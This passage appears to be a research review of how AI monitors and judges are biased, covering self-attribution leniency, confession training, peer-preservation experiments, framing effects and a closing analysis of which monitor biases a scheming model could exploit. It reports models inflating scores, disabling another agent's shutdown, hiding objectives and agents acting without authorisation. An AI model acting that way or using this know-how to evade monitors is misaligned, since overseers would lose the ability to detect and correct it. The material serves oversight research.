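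The study covers ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the paper lists eleven. In the code correctness task, models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in public software projects, and rated their patches on a ten-point scale. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. In the code risk task, the code contained planted comments, written to look like notes from its maintainers, that requested something insecure, such as a database query open to attack. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the model had followed the request.

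Two further tasks involved computer use. The first had 200 prewritten situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. The second was a simulated office in which a model threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Results

The table adds the previous-turn format to the AUROC figures for telling working patches from failing ones.

| Author of the patch | Neutral format | Same turn | Previous turn |
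|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Another model | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Asking for the rating in a separate turn helps only a little. Under the normal model from the worked example, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would miss 63% of the failing patches, compared with 72% in the same-turn format.

The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but according to the matching plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the upper row and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the lower row. If the caption is right, the rows differ in which model was the judge as well as in whether the judge wrote the patches, so part of the gap between them could reflect a difference between the two judges. This doesn't affect the drop along the upper row, where the same judge gave all the ratings.

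In one setting, judges were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the conversation presented the patch as their own work. The ratio doesn't give the absolute risk, since approval could have risen from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. In the same-turn format, some of the leniency may also come from the comment that misled the model while it wrote the patch, because that comment is still in its context when it gives the rating.

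In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real document leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format but 0 in its own conversation. Changes this large were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as equally large changes in the other direction. Lowering the threshold can't catch a leak that the monitor scores 0.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code and found no consistent change in the bias. Longer reasoning weakened it in some cases, and they suggest this is because the extra reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model produced the action.

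### Whether the neutral prompt is merely harsher

A sceptic could argue that the difference in ratings has nothing to do with authorship. Perhaps the neutral prompt sounds like a request for criticism and a follow-up question like a request for reassurance. Ratings under the neutral prompt would then be lower for any action.

Khullar and colleagues reply that a harsher prompt should lower the ratings of other models' actions by the same amount, yet the gap between the formats often disappears for those actions. They also tried several wordings of the neutral prompt, such as asking for an objective or a fair judgment, and the ratings barely changed. The drop in AUROC is also evidence against the explanation that the prompt is uniformly harsher, although scores clustering at the top of a ten-point scale could cause a small drop.

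The essay tests also support the reply. In these, models rated the harmfulness of essays that they hadn't written, and Khullar and colleagues ranked ten models by how much their ratings changed when the format attributed the essays to the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74 points, but seven of the ten became harsher, and the average change was about half a point towards harshness. Placing text in the judge's own turn therefore doesn't always make the judge lenient. (The paper's text describes the essay results as mostly self-favouring, which is hard to reconcile with this ranking.)

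The reply is weaker for the 200 computer-use situations. All of those actions came from an outside source, and judges still rated them as less risky in their own conversation. The formats also differed in more than attribution, since the model assessed an action it might take in the neutral format and one it had supposedly taken in the others. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or chose a safer one instead. A model probably does this when it clearly recognizes the danger, so the omission may exaggerate the average leniency.

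### Self-generated and fixed actions

In the coding tasks, the bias appeared at full strength only when the action was in the judge's own turn and the judge had generated it. A fixed test set can place an action in the judge's turn, but the judge won't have generated it, so the test misses the bias.

Testing on self-generated actions takes more work. The tester needs harmful actions by the very model that will be deployed, and has to collect them again whenever that model changes. Khullar and colleagues got theirs by planting instructions and keeping the cases in which the model complied. Once the actions exist, the tester can measure the bias without knowing which are really harmful, by rating each action i in both formats and taking the difference:

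Δ(i) = rating in the judge's own conversation − rating in the neutral format

A roughly constant Δ is a uniform shift, which a new threshold can correct. The shift is selective if suspicion scores fall mainly for the actions that look worst in the neutral format.

A different comparison is needed to find out whether a monitor is easier on itself than on other models. Monitors differ in strictness and models differ in how badly they behave, so comparing two averages can mislead. In the discussion under Khullar and colleagues' summary of their work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed a way around this. Let S(A, B) be the average suspicion score that model A gives to model B's actions. Suppose that it equals A's strictness plus the danger of B's actions, minus a leniency L when A and B are the same model. Then

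L = [S(A, B) + S(B, A)]/2 − [S(A, A) + S(B, B)]/2

because each model's strictness and danger appear once on both sides of the minus sign and cancel. If A gives B's actions a 6 and its own a 2, while B gives both A's actions and its own a 3, then L is 4.5 − 2.5, or 2 points. Looking only at A's scores would have suggested a leniency of 4.

Khullar and colleagues replied with a grid of code correctness ratings covering every pairing of judge model and author model. In the neutral format, judges showed little self-preference, rating their own patches much as they rated other models' patches. The leniency appeared when the patches were in the judges' own conversations. The commenter, who uses the previous-turn format in research on getting models to confess, concluded that models go easier on themselves in that format.

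The same commenter noticed that most judges rated GPT-5's patches no better than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the task was too easy or the judges uninformative. This finding is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, which is a reason not to rely on the exact values. However, the change in ratings between formats doesn't depend on the neutral ratings being accurate.

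Nobody has yet explained why the bias occurs. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own output. A commenter asked whether part of the effect comes from having the rated text in the conversation twice. The bias also resembles people's attachment to choices they have already made, but this similarity is weak evidence about the cause.

### Why stated authorship has a weaker effect

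Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly telling a judge who had written an insecure patch made little difference. In the neutral format, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their label experiments that stated authorship alone biases judges.

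The two studies' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Chae and colleagues found a difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, about 7% of the range, and one of 0.20 points for research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10, about 2% of the range. A difference of 0.5 points in Khullar and colleagues' test is about 5% of the range. Khullar and colleagues call such differences small because the conversation format had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues could show that a small difference was systematic because they collected 4,800 ratings of selections matched for quality.

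The material being judged may also matter, since Chae and colleagues asked about qualities such as originality, which are more open to opinion than whether a patch opens a security hole. Leaving an action's author unnamed would keep most of a monitor's bias in place if the action still appeared in the monitor's own turn.

### Judging in a fresh context

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This takes more computation, because the judge has to process everything again. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code already judges from outside the agent's conversation.

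A fresh context removes only the leniency that comes from the conversation. If the same model judges the action, it still has the blind spots it had when it chose it, and any preference for its own style.

Khullar and colleagues didn't test long sessions, in which software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. It is unknown whether a model is still lenient towards an action that it sees only in such a summary. They also had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without being steered into it. The effect could also be larger in deployment than they measured. According to the paper's limitations section, the patches in the same-turn test came from runs in which nobody had asked for a rating, so the judges weren't rating entirely live output.

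### Training models to confess

A judge in a fresh context knows only what the transcript contains, while the model that acted may know more. Some researchers therefore train models to report on their own conduct. Khullar and colleagues found that judges were lenient when the content they judged was presented as their own, and they cite the confessions method of Joglekar and colleagues as a form of monitoring that presents content this way. However, a related kind of training has made models much more candid about their own conduct.

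In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. The trained model then worked on four tasks of 20 to 150 turns, under instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

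When asked directly, the untrained model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives by direct questioning rose from 0 to 0.98. False confessions occurred in at most 1% of runs without a hidden objective. A separate GPT-4.1 monitor that read the transcripts detected almost nothing, but Li and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks that are difficult for such monitors.

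So leniency in a model's own conversation isn't inevitable, and asking the model can uncover things that an outside judge misses. But the trained model only had to report an objective written in its instructions, and it did so whether or not it had carried the objective out. A scheming model's aims would come from its training, so the conversation would contain no statement of them for it to repeat. Asking whether the model's behaviour had been harmful also worked less well than asking about a hidden objective, and a monitor usually has to assess harm.

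Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe a serious side effect of the training in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*. A model trained in much the same way gave wrong answers to 48% of factual questions that the untrained model had answered correctly, and a model trained with the original recipe did so on 43%. They conclude that the technique is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use. When they trained on the model's real mistakes instead of invented ones, the error rate fell to 11%, close to that of the untrained model, but the honesty carried over much less well to hidden objectives.

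Even after training, the models rejected other wrong answers more often than their own. Both versions rejected wrong answers that they would never give 89% of the time. When the model itself had produced the wrong answer, the version trained on invented mistakes rejected it 27% of the time, and the version trained on real mistakes rejected it 47% of the time. Much of this gap may be due to errors in the model's knowledge, which often lead it to give a wrong answer and would also lead it to accept that answer. All of these results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single training run per version.

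### Leniency, protection and collusion

Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups without permission, and its monitor gives the deletion a suspicion score of 2 out of 10, where a careful reader would give it a 9.

A monitor may be lenient towards an action because it appears in the monitor's own conversation. For example, it wrongly rates a deletion there as fairly safe, but gives the same deletion a higher risk score if the operator shows it in a fresh context.

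Alternatively, the monitor may be protecting the agent. It recognises that the deletion was forbidden but gives it a score of 2 because it has read that a high score will get the agent shut down. The agent doesn't know about this. Judging the deletion in a fresh context doesn't help if that context still mentions the shutdown, but the score should rise once the operator removes that information.

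The agent and the monitor could also be following a shared plan, in which the agent deletes the backups because it expects the monitor to let the deletion through, and the monitor does so. Replacing the monitor with a model that has no part in the plan would prevent this, but hiding the consequences of the score would not.

The operator sees the same 2 each time. Khullar and colleagues, whose models were very unlikely to be scheming, conclude that showing a model isn't scheming doesn't rule out failures that look like collusion, and that finding such a failure isn't strong evidence of scheming.

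### Peer preservation

A team at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz has reported that AI models appear to protect other models, a behavior it calls peer preservation. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the team tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model worked at a fictional company, where it either evaluated another AI agent or managed the files that contained it, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the agent's shutdown. The prompts never asked the models to prevent the shutdown. The models learned about their relationship with the agent from documents they came across during the task.

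All seven models protected the other agent in a significant share of trials. Some inflated its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the agent above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an agent with which it had a good history, which is a separate behavior from falsifying scores.

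Earlier in 2026, Google DeepMind researchers had cast doubt on related experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. They found that the resistance almost vanished when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers this criticism, but the models may still have been acting out a familiar kind of story, and the team itself lists role-playing as a possible explanation.

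*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, but the effect sizes were less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the published values, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, it also got results that differed from its published ones.

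The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, protection of the employee didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI agent, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to cause someone's dismissal would fit better, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Lenient reading of the evidence does not explain all of the protection. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and justified going against them. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, classified the transcripts, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

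These experiments did not test collusion, because the other agent appeared only in records, files and finished outputs and could not cooperate. AI agents have coordinated outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had built a message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. This was cooperation between agents, not a monitor joining the plan of the agent it was supposed to check.

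## Sensitivity to framing

Framing is information that accompanies the judged content without changing it, such as a notice about the consequences of a low score, another reviewer's opinion, or the agent's own explanation of its actions. In the peer preservation experiments, several models raised another agent's score after reading that a low score would lead to that agent being shut down, even though its answers had not changed.

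A judge is biased by framing when irrelevant framing changes its verdict, or when it gives relevant framing far more weight than it deserves. Giving some weight to a competent reviewer's honest note isn't bias, because the note is evidence.

### Who supplies the framing

| Source | Examples | Transcripts affected |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer, who writes the monitor's prompt | Wording of the question, notices about consequences | All, in the same way |
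| A third party | A reviewer's note, a label from an earlier screening, a claim about what most people think | Those with a note or label |
| The monitored model | Its stated reasoning, its reports of progress | Potentially all, with different content in each |

The source of the framing determines which transcripts contain it. The overseer's prompt is the same for every transcript, so its effect should resemble the uniform shift in the worked example. A new threshold corrects this shift if the operator sets it with the exact prompt in use. A reviewer's note or an agent's explanation varies between transcripts, so it can lower the suspicion scores of harmful transcripts in particular.

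### Notices about consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge becomes more lenient when its verdict has consequences for the model it judges. The study used a fixed set of 1,520 answers. Some were safe, some were refusals and some were openly harmful. The rest were borderline, such as an answer that accurately describes dangerous mixtures of household chemicals but leaves out the safety advice.

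Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In the baseline condition, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three conditions added a short notice about a different consequence: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

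Gupta and colleagues expected notices threatening retraining or shutdown to make judges more lenient, and a notice of wide deployment to make them stricter. All three notices mostly made judges more lenient. In the largest case the paper highlights, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of the borderline answers to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment notice. One passage of the paper attributes this drop to the shutdown notice, but the results tables list it under deployment.

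DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge whose reasoning they examined. They searched it for terms such as "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users", and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the notice changed verdicts without appearing in the judge's reasoning, so an overseer who read that reasoning would find no sign of the notice's effect.

### How far the result goes

The claim that leniency is systematic is based on 72 comparisons, one for each combination of judge, notice, type of answer and safety dataset. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of them as lenient, but that count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. In the detailed tables, the share of flagged answers fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

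Leaving out the unchanged comparisons doesn't remove the effect, since chance would rarely produce 46 falls and 16 rises. But the 72 comparisons aren't independent, because each baseline run serves for all three notices. A baseline that happened to flag many answers would make all three look lenient. Averaging over the three notices leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 moved towards leniency, five towards strictness and two not at all. Chance would produce an imbalance that large towards leniency less than 1% of the time, so the shift is probably real for these answers.

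The effect is small on average and depends heavily on the dataset. Over all 72 comparisons, the share of flagged answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points. The averages printed in the paper are larger and don't match its detailed tables. On borderline answers, the share fell by 5.9 points for HarmBench but only 1.3 for WildGuard, the other safety dataset, where it fell in 16 of the 36 comparisons and rose in 13. The drop from 33.1% to 23.3% is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of a similar notice.

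The experiment also had no neutral notice. Every notice began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the baseline had no notice at all. A notice about the weather with the same opening would have shown whether the consequences mattered or whether any prominent addition makes these judges flag less. The deployment notice had an effect in an unexpected direction, which is some reason to suspect that any prominent addition would do. Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that high stakes of any kind trigger a habit of avoiding conflict.

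The keyword search is weak evidence that the reasoning did not mention the notice. A judge could write "this model may suffer for my answer" without matching any listed phrase. The search found no matches, even though the list includes ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production" that would probably appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. The search may have failed, or it may not have received the full reasoning. The results tables also list only about 3,460 verdicts by DeepSeek-R1 under the three notices, not 4,560. In the peer preservation experiments, by contrast, Kimi K2.5 nearly always acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning when it protected the other agent.

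Gupta and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and all three judges they tested are older or smaller than the models that leading companies now use as monitors. Still, people also tend to rate more leniently when their ratings affect the person rated, and an operator has little reason to mention consequences in a monitor's prompt.

If an operator does include such a notice, setting the threshold with the notice in place should correct much of the effect. Qwen2.5-72B's results fit this. Under the retraining notice, it flagged fewer borderline HarmBench answers (32.7% instead of 38.7%) but also fewer safe ones (7.3% instead of 10.0%). In the worked example's normal model, the two groups' scores are about 1.0 standard deviation apart with or without the notice, so the notice shifted the scores without making the judge worse at telling the groups apart.

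### Equivalent instructions

Even a change in wording that adds no information can change verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions meant to ask the same thing, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate". They also repeated one of the two instructions unchanged. Their measure is

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

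A value of −0.05 means that rewording changes about five more verdicts in a hundred than plain repetition does. Gupta and colleagues don't report repeating the same wording, although DeepSeek-R1's outputs were partly random.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −0.057 |
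| Choose the better answer | A or B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss of agreement that matters in practice, after seeing the first results but before the analysis. Only the losses for coherence and correctness clearly exceed this threshold once the analysis allows for similarities between judges from the same company. For yes-or-no judgments of correctness, the loss ranged from 0.012 for Gemma 4 31B and one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.140 for Magistral Small. The loss for Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.030.

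Of these tasks, rating coherence is the most similar to assigning a suspicion score, because the judge must place an item on a scale. Most disagreements in the coherence ratings were by one point, and merging the scale into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. A monitor with a threshold also divides its scores into high and low, so its loss should be less than 0.181.

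If rewording changes six binary verdicts in a hundred, the share of flagged answers changes by six points when all six move in the same direction, and by less when they don't. Rewording alone could therefore cause a change as large as the 1.6-point average in the experiment with consequences.

Two important gaps in *JudgeSense* are that it includes no OpenAI models and that no independent person or model checked whether the paired instructions mean the same thing. The new version replaces one that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. The withdrawn version was the source of the finding, mentioned in the section on position bias, that eight of nine judges always chose the first answer. Because that version placed the correct answer first in every pair, a judge that always chose the first answer was also always right, so the finding no longer counts as evidence of position bias.

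### Prompts that make a judge too harsh

The overseer's wording can also make a judge stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge, without running any tests, whether short programs met a written requirement. Each problem came with a correct and a faulty program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer prompt asked the model to follow any "no" with an explanation and a corrected program.

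A false alarm is a correct program the judge rejects, and a miss is a faulty program it accepts. The table shows results for HumanEval's programming problems.

| Judge | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with explanation and fix | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
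| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the correct programs under the longer prompt, but it also caught the last four faulty ones. Jin and Chen found that 48% of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on requirements that the models had invented.

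The explanation can't have led the judge to its verdict, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. The request to explain and fix the fault probably suggested to the judge that there was one. The result therefore doesn't contradict Wahi's finding that a code judge agreed slightly more with the reference scores when it wrote its reasons before the score.

For Gemini, the longer prompt acted much like a lower threshold for raising an alarm. Under the normal model, correct and faulty programs were 2.0 standard deviations apart with both prompts. If a monitor returns a numerical score, an operator who wants it to be stricter can get the same result more predictably by moving the threshold. With a yes-or-no monitor, the operator has to change the prompt and measure both error rates again after every edit.

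The programs were short textbook exercises, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models probably reject fewer correct programs, but the study shows that trying to make a judge more careful by asking for more detail can do harm.

### A false note from an expert

Monitors and judges often receive outside opinions along with a transcript, such as a reviewer's comment or a label from a cheaper first screening. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges ignore mistaken opinions when they can check the facts themselves. The four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) could run code, query databases and inspect files.

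The judges decided whether agents had completed tasks from five datasets whose results a program could verify. Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority decision counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a note in its prompt that contradicted this verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet (if the judge had found the task complete) or had met them all (if it had not).

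The note overturned some of each judge's correct verdicts on every dataset, up to 40% depending on the judge and dataset. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database, and the judge queried the database and confirmed that all the rows were there. Without the note, the judge gave the run 0.99, but with the note it gave 0.70 and failed the run because of the expert's opinion.

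Some of the flips may be noise, because the flip rate includes verdicts that would have changed in a rerun without the note. Taking the majority vote of three runs limits this noise, and the details of the note mattered in ways that noise can't explain. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the errors in failed runs. Its list grew most when the note stated that an error was present, and much less when the note asked the judge to check for one. Confident notes had more effect than hedged ones, and notes attributed to a domain expert had more effect than those attributed to another language model. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

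On four of the five datasets, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success. In a monitor, misleading notes would therefore cause false alarms more easily than misses. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where the false claim of success overturned more correct verdicts.

### Why checking the facts doesn't prevent it

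Brown and colleagues had three other models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's earlier run. In 75% of the cases for Opus 4.7 and 67% for Sonnet 4.6, the judge had investigated as before and reached the right conclusion in its own words, but then gave the verdict in the note. The two open models more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence. (One of the three models that sorted the cases was Opus 4.7 itself.)

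The Claude judges' verdicts flipped slightly more often in runs with more investigation steps, while the open models' verdicts flipped less often. The correlations are weak (0.12 to 0.27 in magnitude), and difficult tasks may both require more steps and leave more doubt, so the correlations don't show that longer investigation makes a judge easier to mislead.

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews worked better than the other remedies. It reduced the share of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. A checklist that required the judge to cite evidence for each requirement barely helped, as the note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

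Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often real notes are right. Suppose a judge is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer writes a note on every case, and the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose also that a note changes verdicts at the rates above, and only when it disagrees with them. The table shows how the number of correct verdicts differs from the number without notes.

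| Reviewer's accuracy | Notes without the warning | Notes with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +25 | +12 |
| 60% | −34 | −6 |

The warning removes half of the benefit of a good reviewer's notes, but it prevents most of the damage from a poor reviewer's. An operator who knows how accurate the notes are could instead have the judge decide without seeing them, then combine the judge's opinion with the reviewer's by a fixed rule, so that a note's weight doesn't depend on how confidently it is phrased.

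### Majority opinion and invented citations

*Justice or Prejudice?* introduced CALM, a collection of twelve bias tests for judges. The majority-opinion test adds a sentence claiming that most people, for instance 90%, prefer the worse of two answers. The authority test adds an invented citation to the worse answer. In these tests, several of the twelve biases affected even strong judges of the time.

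In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated nine of CALM's twelve tests with newer judges. They used two language models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run. CALM had always shown the better answer first, so they shuffled the order.

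Bias was measured as the share of verdicts that change when the cue appears, minus the share that change when the judge sees the original prompt again. A judge counted as biased if this excess was clearly above 5%. The claimed majority biased five of the eight typed models but none of the five language-model judges from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6%, too close to the limit to count, while two typed models built on it had excesses of 26% and 27%. Turning a language model into a cheap classifier can thus bring back a weakness that the original has largely lost. This matters for monitoring because operators are most likely to want a cheap classifier when a monitor must read every action.

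Citations had the opposite effect to the one CALM described. The typed models marked down the answer with the invented citation. When that was the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, and when it was the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. The 2026 language models also chose the better answer less often when it had a citation. CALM put citations only on the worse answer, where a judge that penalizes them looks accurate. It is unclear whether this penalty is a bias, because the citations were false and some were implausible. A test with genuine citations would settle this.

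Lukassen and colleagues included a neutral control, which the experiment with consequences lacked. Notes about an assistant's supposed identity, such as its religion, changed no more verdicts than the control, a note that called it a software engineer. Without that control, the small effect of adding any note would have looked like prejudice.

In several tests, including the majority and authority tests, the typical typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts matter when a monitor compares the probability with a threshold.

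The judges in the 2026 study resisted a claimed majority, but those in Brown and colleagues' study deferred to a claimed expert. This may be partly because the two studies used mostly different models. The expert's note was also more specific. It addressed whether the agent had met its requirements, and a reviewer might know something about this that the judge had overlooked, whereas a majority's preference between two answers is weak evidence of which is better.

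### The monitored model's own account

A transcript may include the monitored model's stated reasoning about what it is doing and why. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges called more failed runs successful when the agent's stated reasoning changed but its actions and their results stayed the same.

Withholding the reasoning from the monitor would be the simplest way to prevent the monitored model from using it to influence the verdict, but the reasoning can also be the clearest evidence of misconduct. OpenAI's long-running model described evading a scanner in its reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro described inflating another agent's score. From the actions alone, the first might have looked like an ordinary change of method and the second like a grading mistake.

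The evidence on withholding an agent's reasoning from the judge is mixed. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the unaltered reasoning, most judges recognised fewer of the successful runs, with the largest drop, 13 percentage points, for OpenAI's o4-mini. These runs consisted of actions on web pages, such as clicking on a numbered element, which are hard to interpret without an explanation. Anthropic, however, found that its classifier for Claude Code did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's prose and tool results. A command that deletes a folder is easier to interpret without an explanation than a click on a numbered element.

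The two results also concern different questions. *Gaming the Judge* examined whether an agent had completed its task, while Anthropic examined whether the agent had stayed within its permission. An agent's explanation of its goal helps in judging whether the task is complete. But permission depends on what the user authorised, and the agent's opinion of that cannot replace the user's own messages.

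### Checking the account against the actions

An operator can also keep the reasoning and instruct the judge to verify it. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that warned judges not to trust the agent's reasoning and told them to rely on its actions and on screenshots. In one test, altered reasoning raised the share of failed runs that judges accepted by 7.5 percentage points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 27 points for GPT-4o. The warning reduced these increases to 3 and 18 points. Giving the judge a checklist of requirements also helped, but less consistently.

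Judges that these remedies made harder to mislead also rejected more of the runs that had succeeded, so the remedies seem mostly to have made judges stricter in general. Brown and colleagues' results suggest another limit, since their judges often checked the facts correctly and then disregarded them. A program can do some of the checking. For instance, if an agent claims that all tests passed, the program can look up the result in the log and show it to the judge next to the claim.

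Another option is to run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and flag the transcript if either score exceeds the threshold. The reasoning can then add suspicion but can't cancel the suspicion raised by the actions. Suppose, as in the worked example, that harmless transcripts average 0 and harmful ones 3 when the monitor reads only the actions. When it also reads the reasoning, harmful transcripts average 5 if the reasoning admits the harm and 2 if it makes the action look acceptable, while harmless ones still average 0. To keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 1%, each run can have a rate of at most 0.5%, so the threshold for both rises from 2.33 to 2.58.

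| What the monitor reads | Miss rate if 30% of harmful transcripts admit the harm | Miss rate if none do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25% | 25% |
| Actions and reasoning together | 44% | 63% |
| Both versions, flag if either is suspicious | 17–24% | 24–34% |

The ranges depend on how much the two runs' mistakes overlap. With these invented numbers, running both versions is the best choice if a fair share of harmful transcripts contain an admission, although it doubles the cost. If none do, the second run may only add false alarms, and raising the threshold to offset them can leave the operator worse off than using the actions alone.

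How often agents admit harm in their reasoning can also change over time. *Gaming the Judge* cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that models can learn to hide misconduct in their reasoning when developers train them against a monitor that reads it. Developers who want the reasoning to remain useful as evidence therefore have a reason not to train on the monitor's scores, even if the monitor reads the reasoning in deployment.

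## Which biases a scheming model could make use of

A monitored model writes its own account of what it did, but it doesn't write the monitor's prompt or choose the model that does the monitoring. A scheming model that wanted lower suspicion scores could therefore make use of some biases and not others. To do so deliberately, it would need all of the following to be true:

1. The monitor's score depends on a feature that has no bearing on whether the action is harmful.
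2. The monitored model controls that feature.
3. The model can foresee which way the feature moves the score.
4. It can supply the feature without giving up its aim or leaving other evidence.
5. The overseers have not removed the dependence.

The first premise is enough for a bias to cause misses. The other four determine whether a model could cause those misses on purpose by making the feature more common in its harmful transcripts than it was in the developer's tests.

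### Who controls each feature

| Feature | Does it move a monitor's score? | Who controls it? | Can the model foresee the direction? | What would using it cost the model? | Can the overseer remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two answers | No, if the monitor reads one transcript | Overseer | Hardly, since it differs by judge | Not in its power | Yes, by swapping |
| Place of an action in a long transcript | Yes | Partly the task, partly the model | Roughly | Extra steps, all in the log | Partly, by checking as the transcript grows |
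| Length of the text | In some judges | Model | Poorly | Little | Partly |
| Format and tone | Yes, in small safety judges | Model | Poorly | Little | Largely, by withholding or converting prose |
| Output of a related model | Not measured for suspicion scores | Overseer, who picks the monitor | No need to | Nothing | Mostly, by using another family |
| Action in the monitor's own conversation | Yes | Overseer | No need to | Nothing | Yes, with a fresh context |
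| Wording of the monitor's prompt | Yes | Overseer | Not in its power | Not in its power | Mostly, through the threshold |
| Notes from third parties | Yes, for judges of finished tasks | Third party | Not in its power | Not in its power | Partly |
| The model's own account | Yes | Model | Better than for the other features | The account has to fit the log | Partly, at a price |

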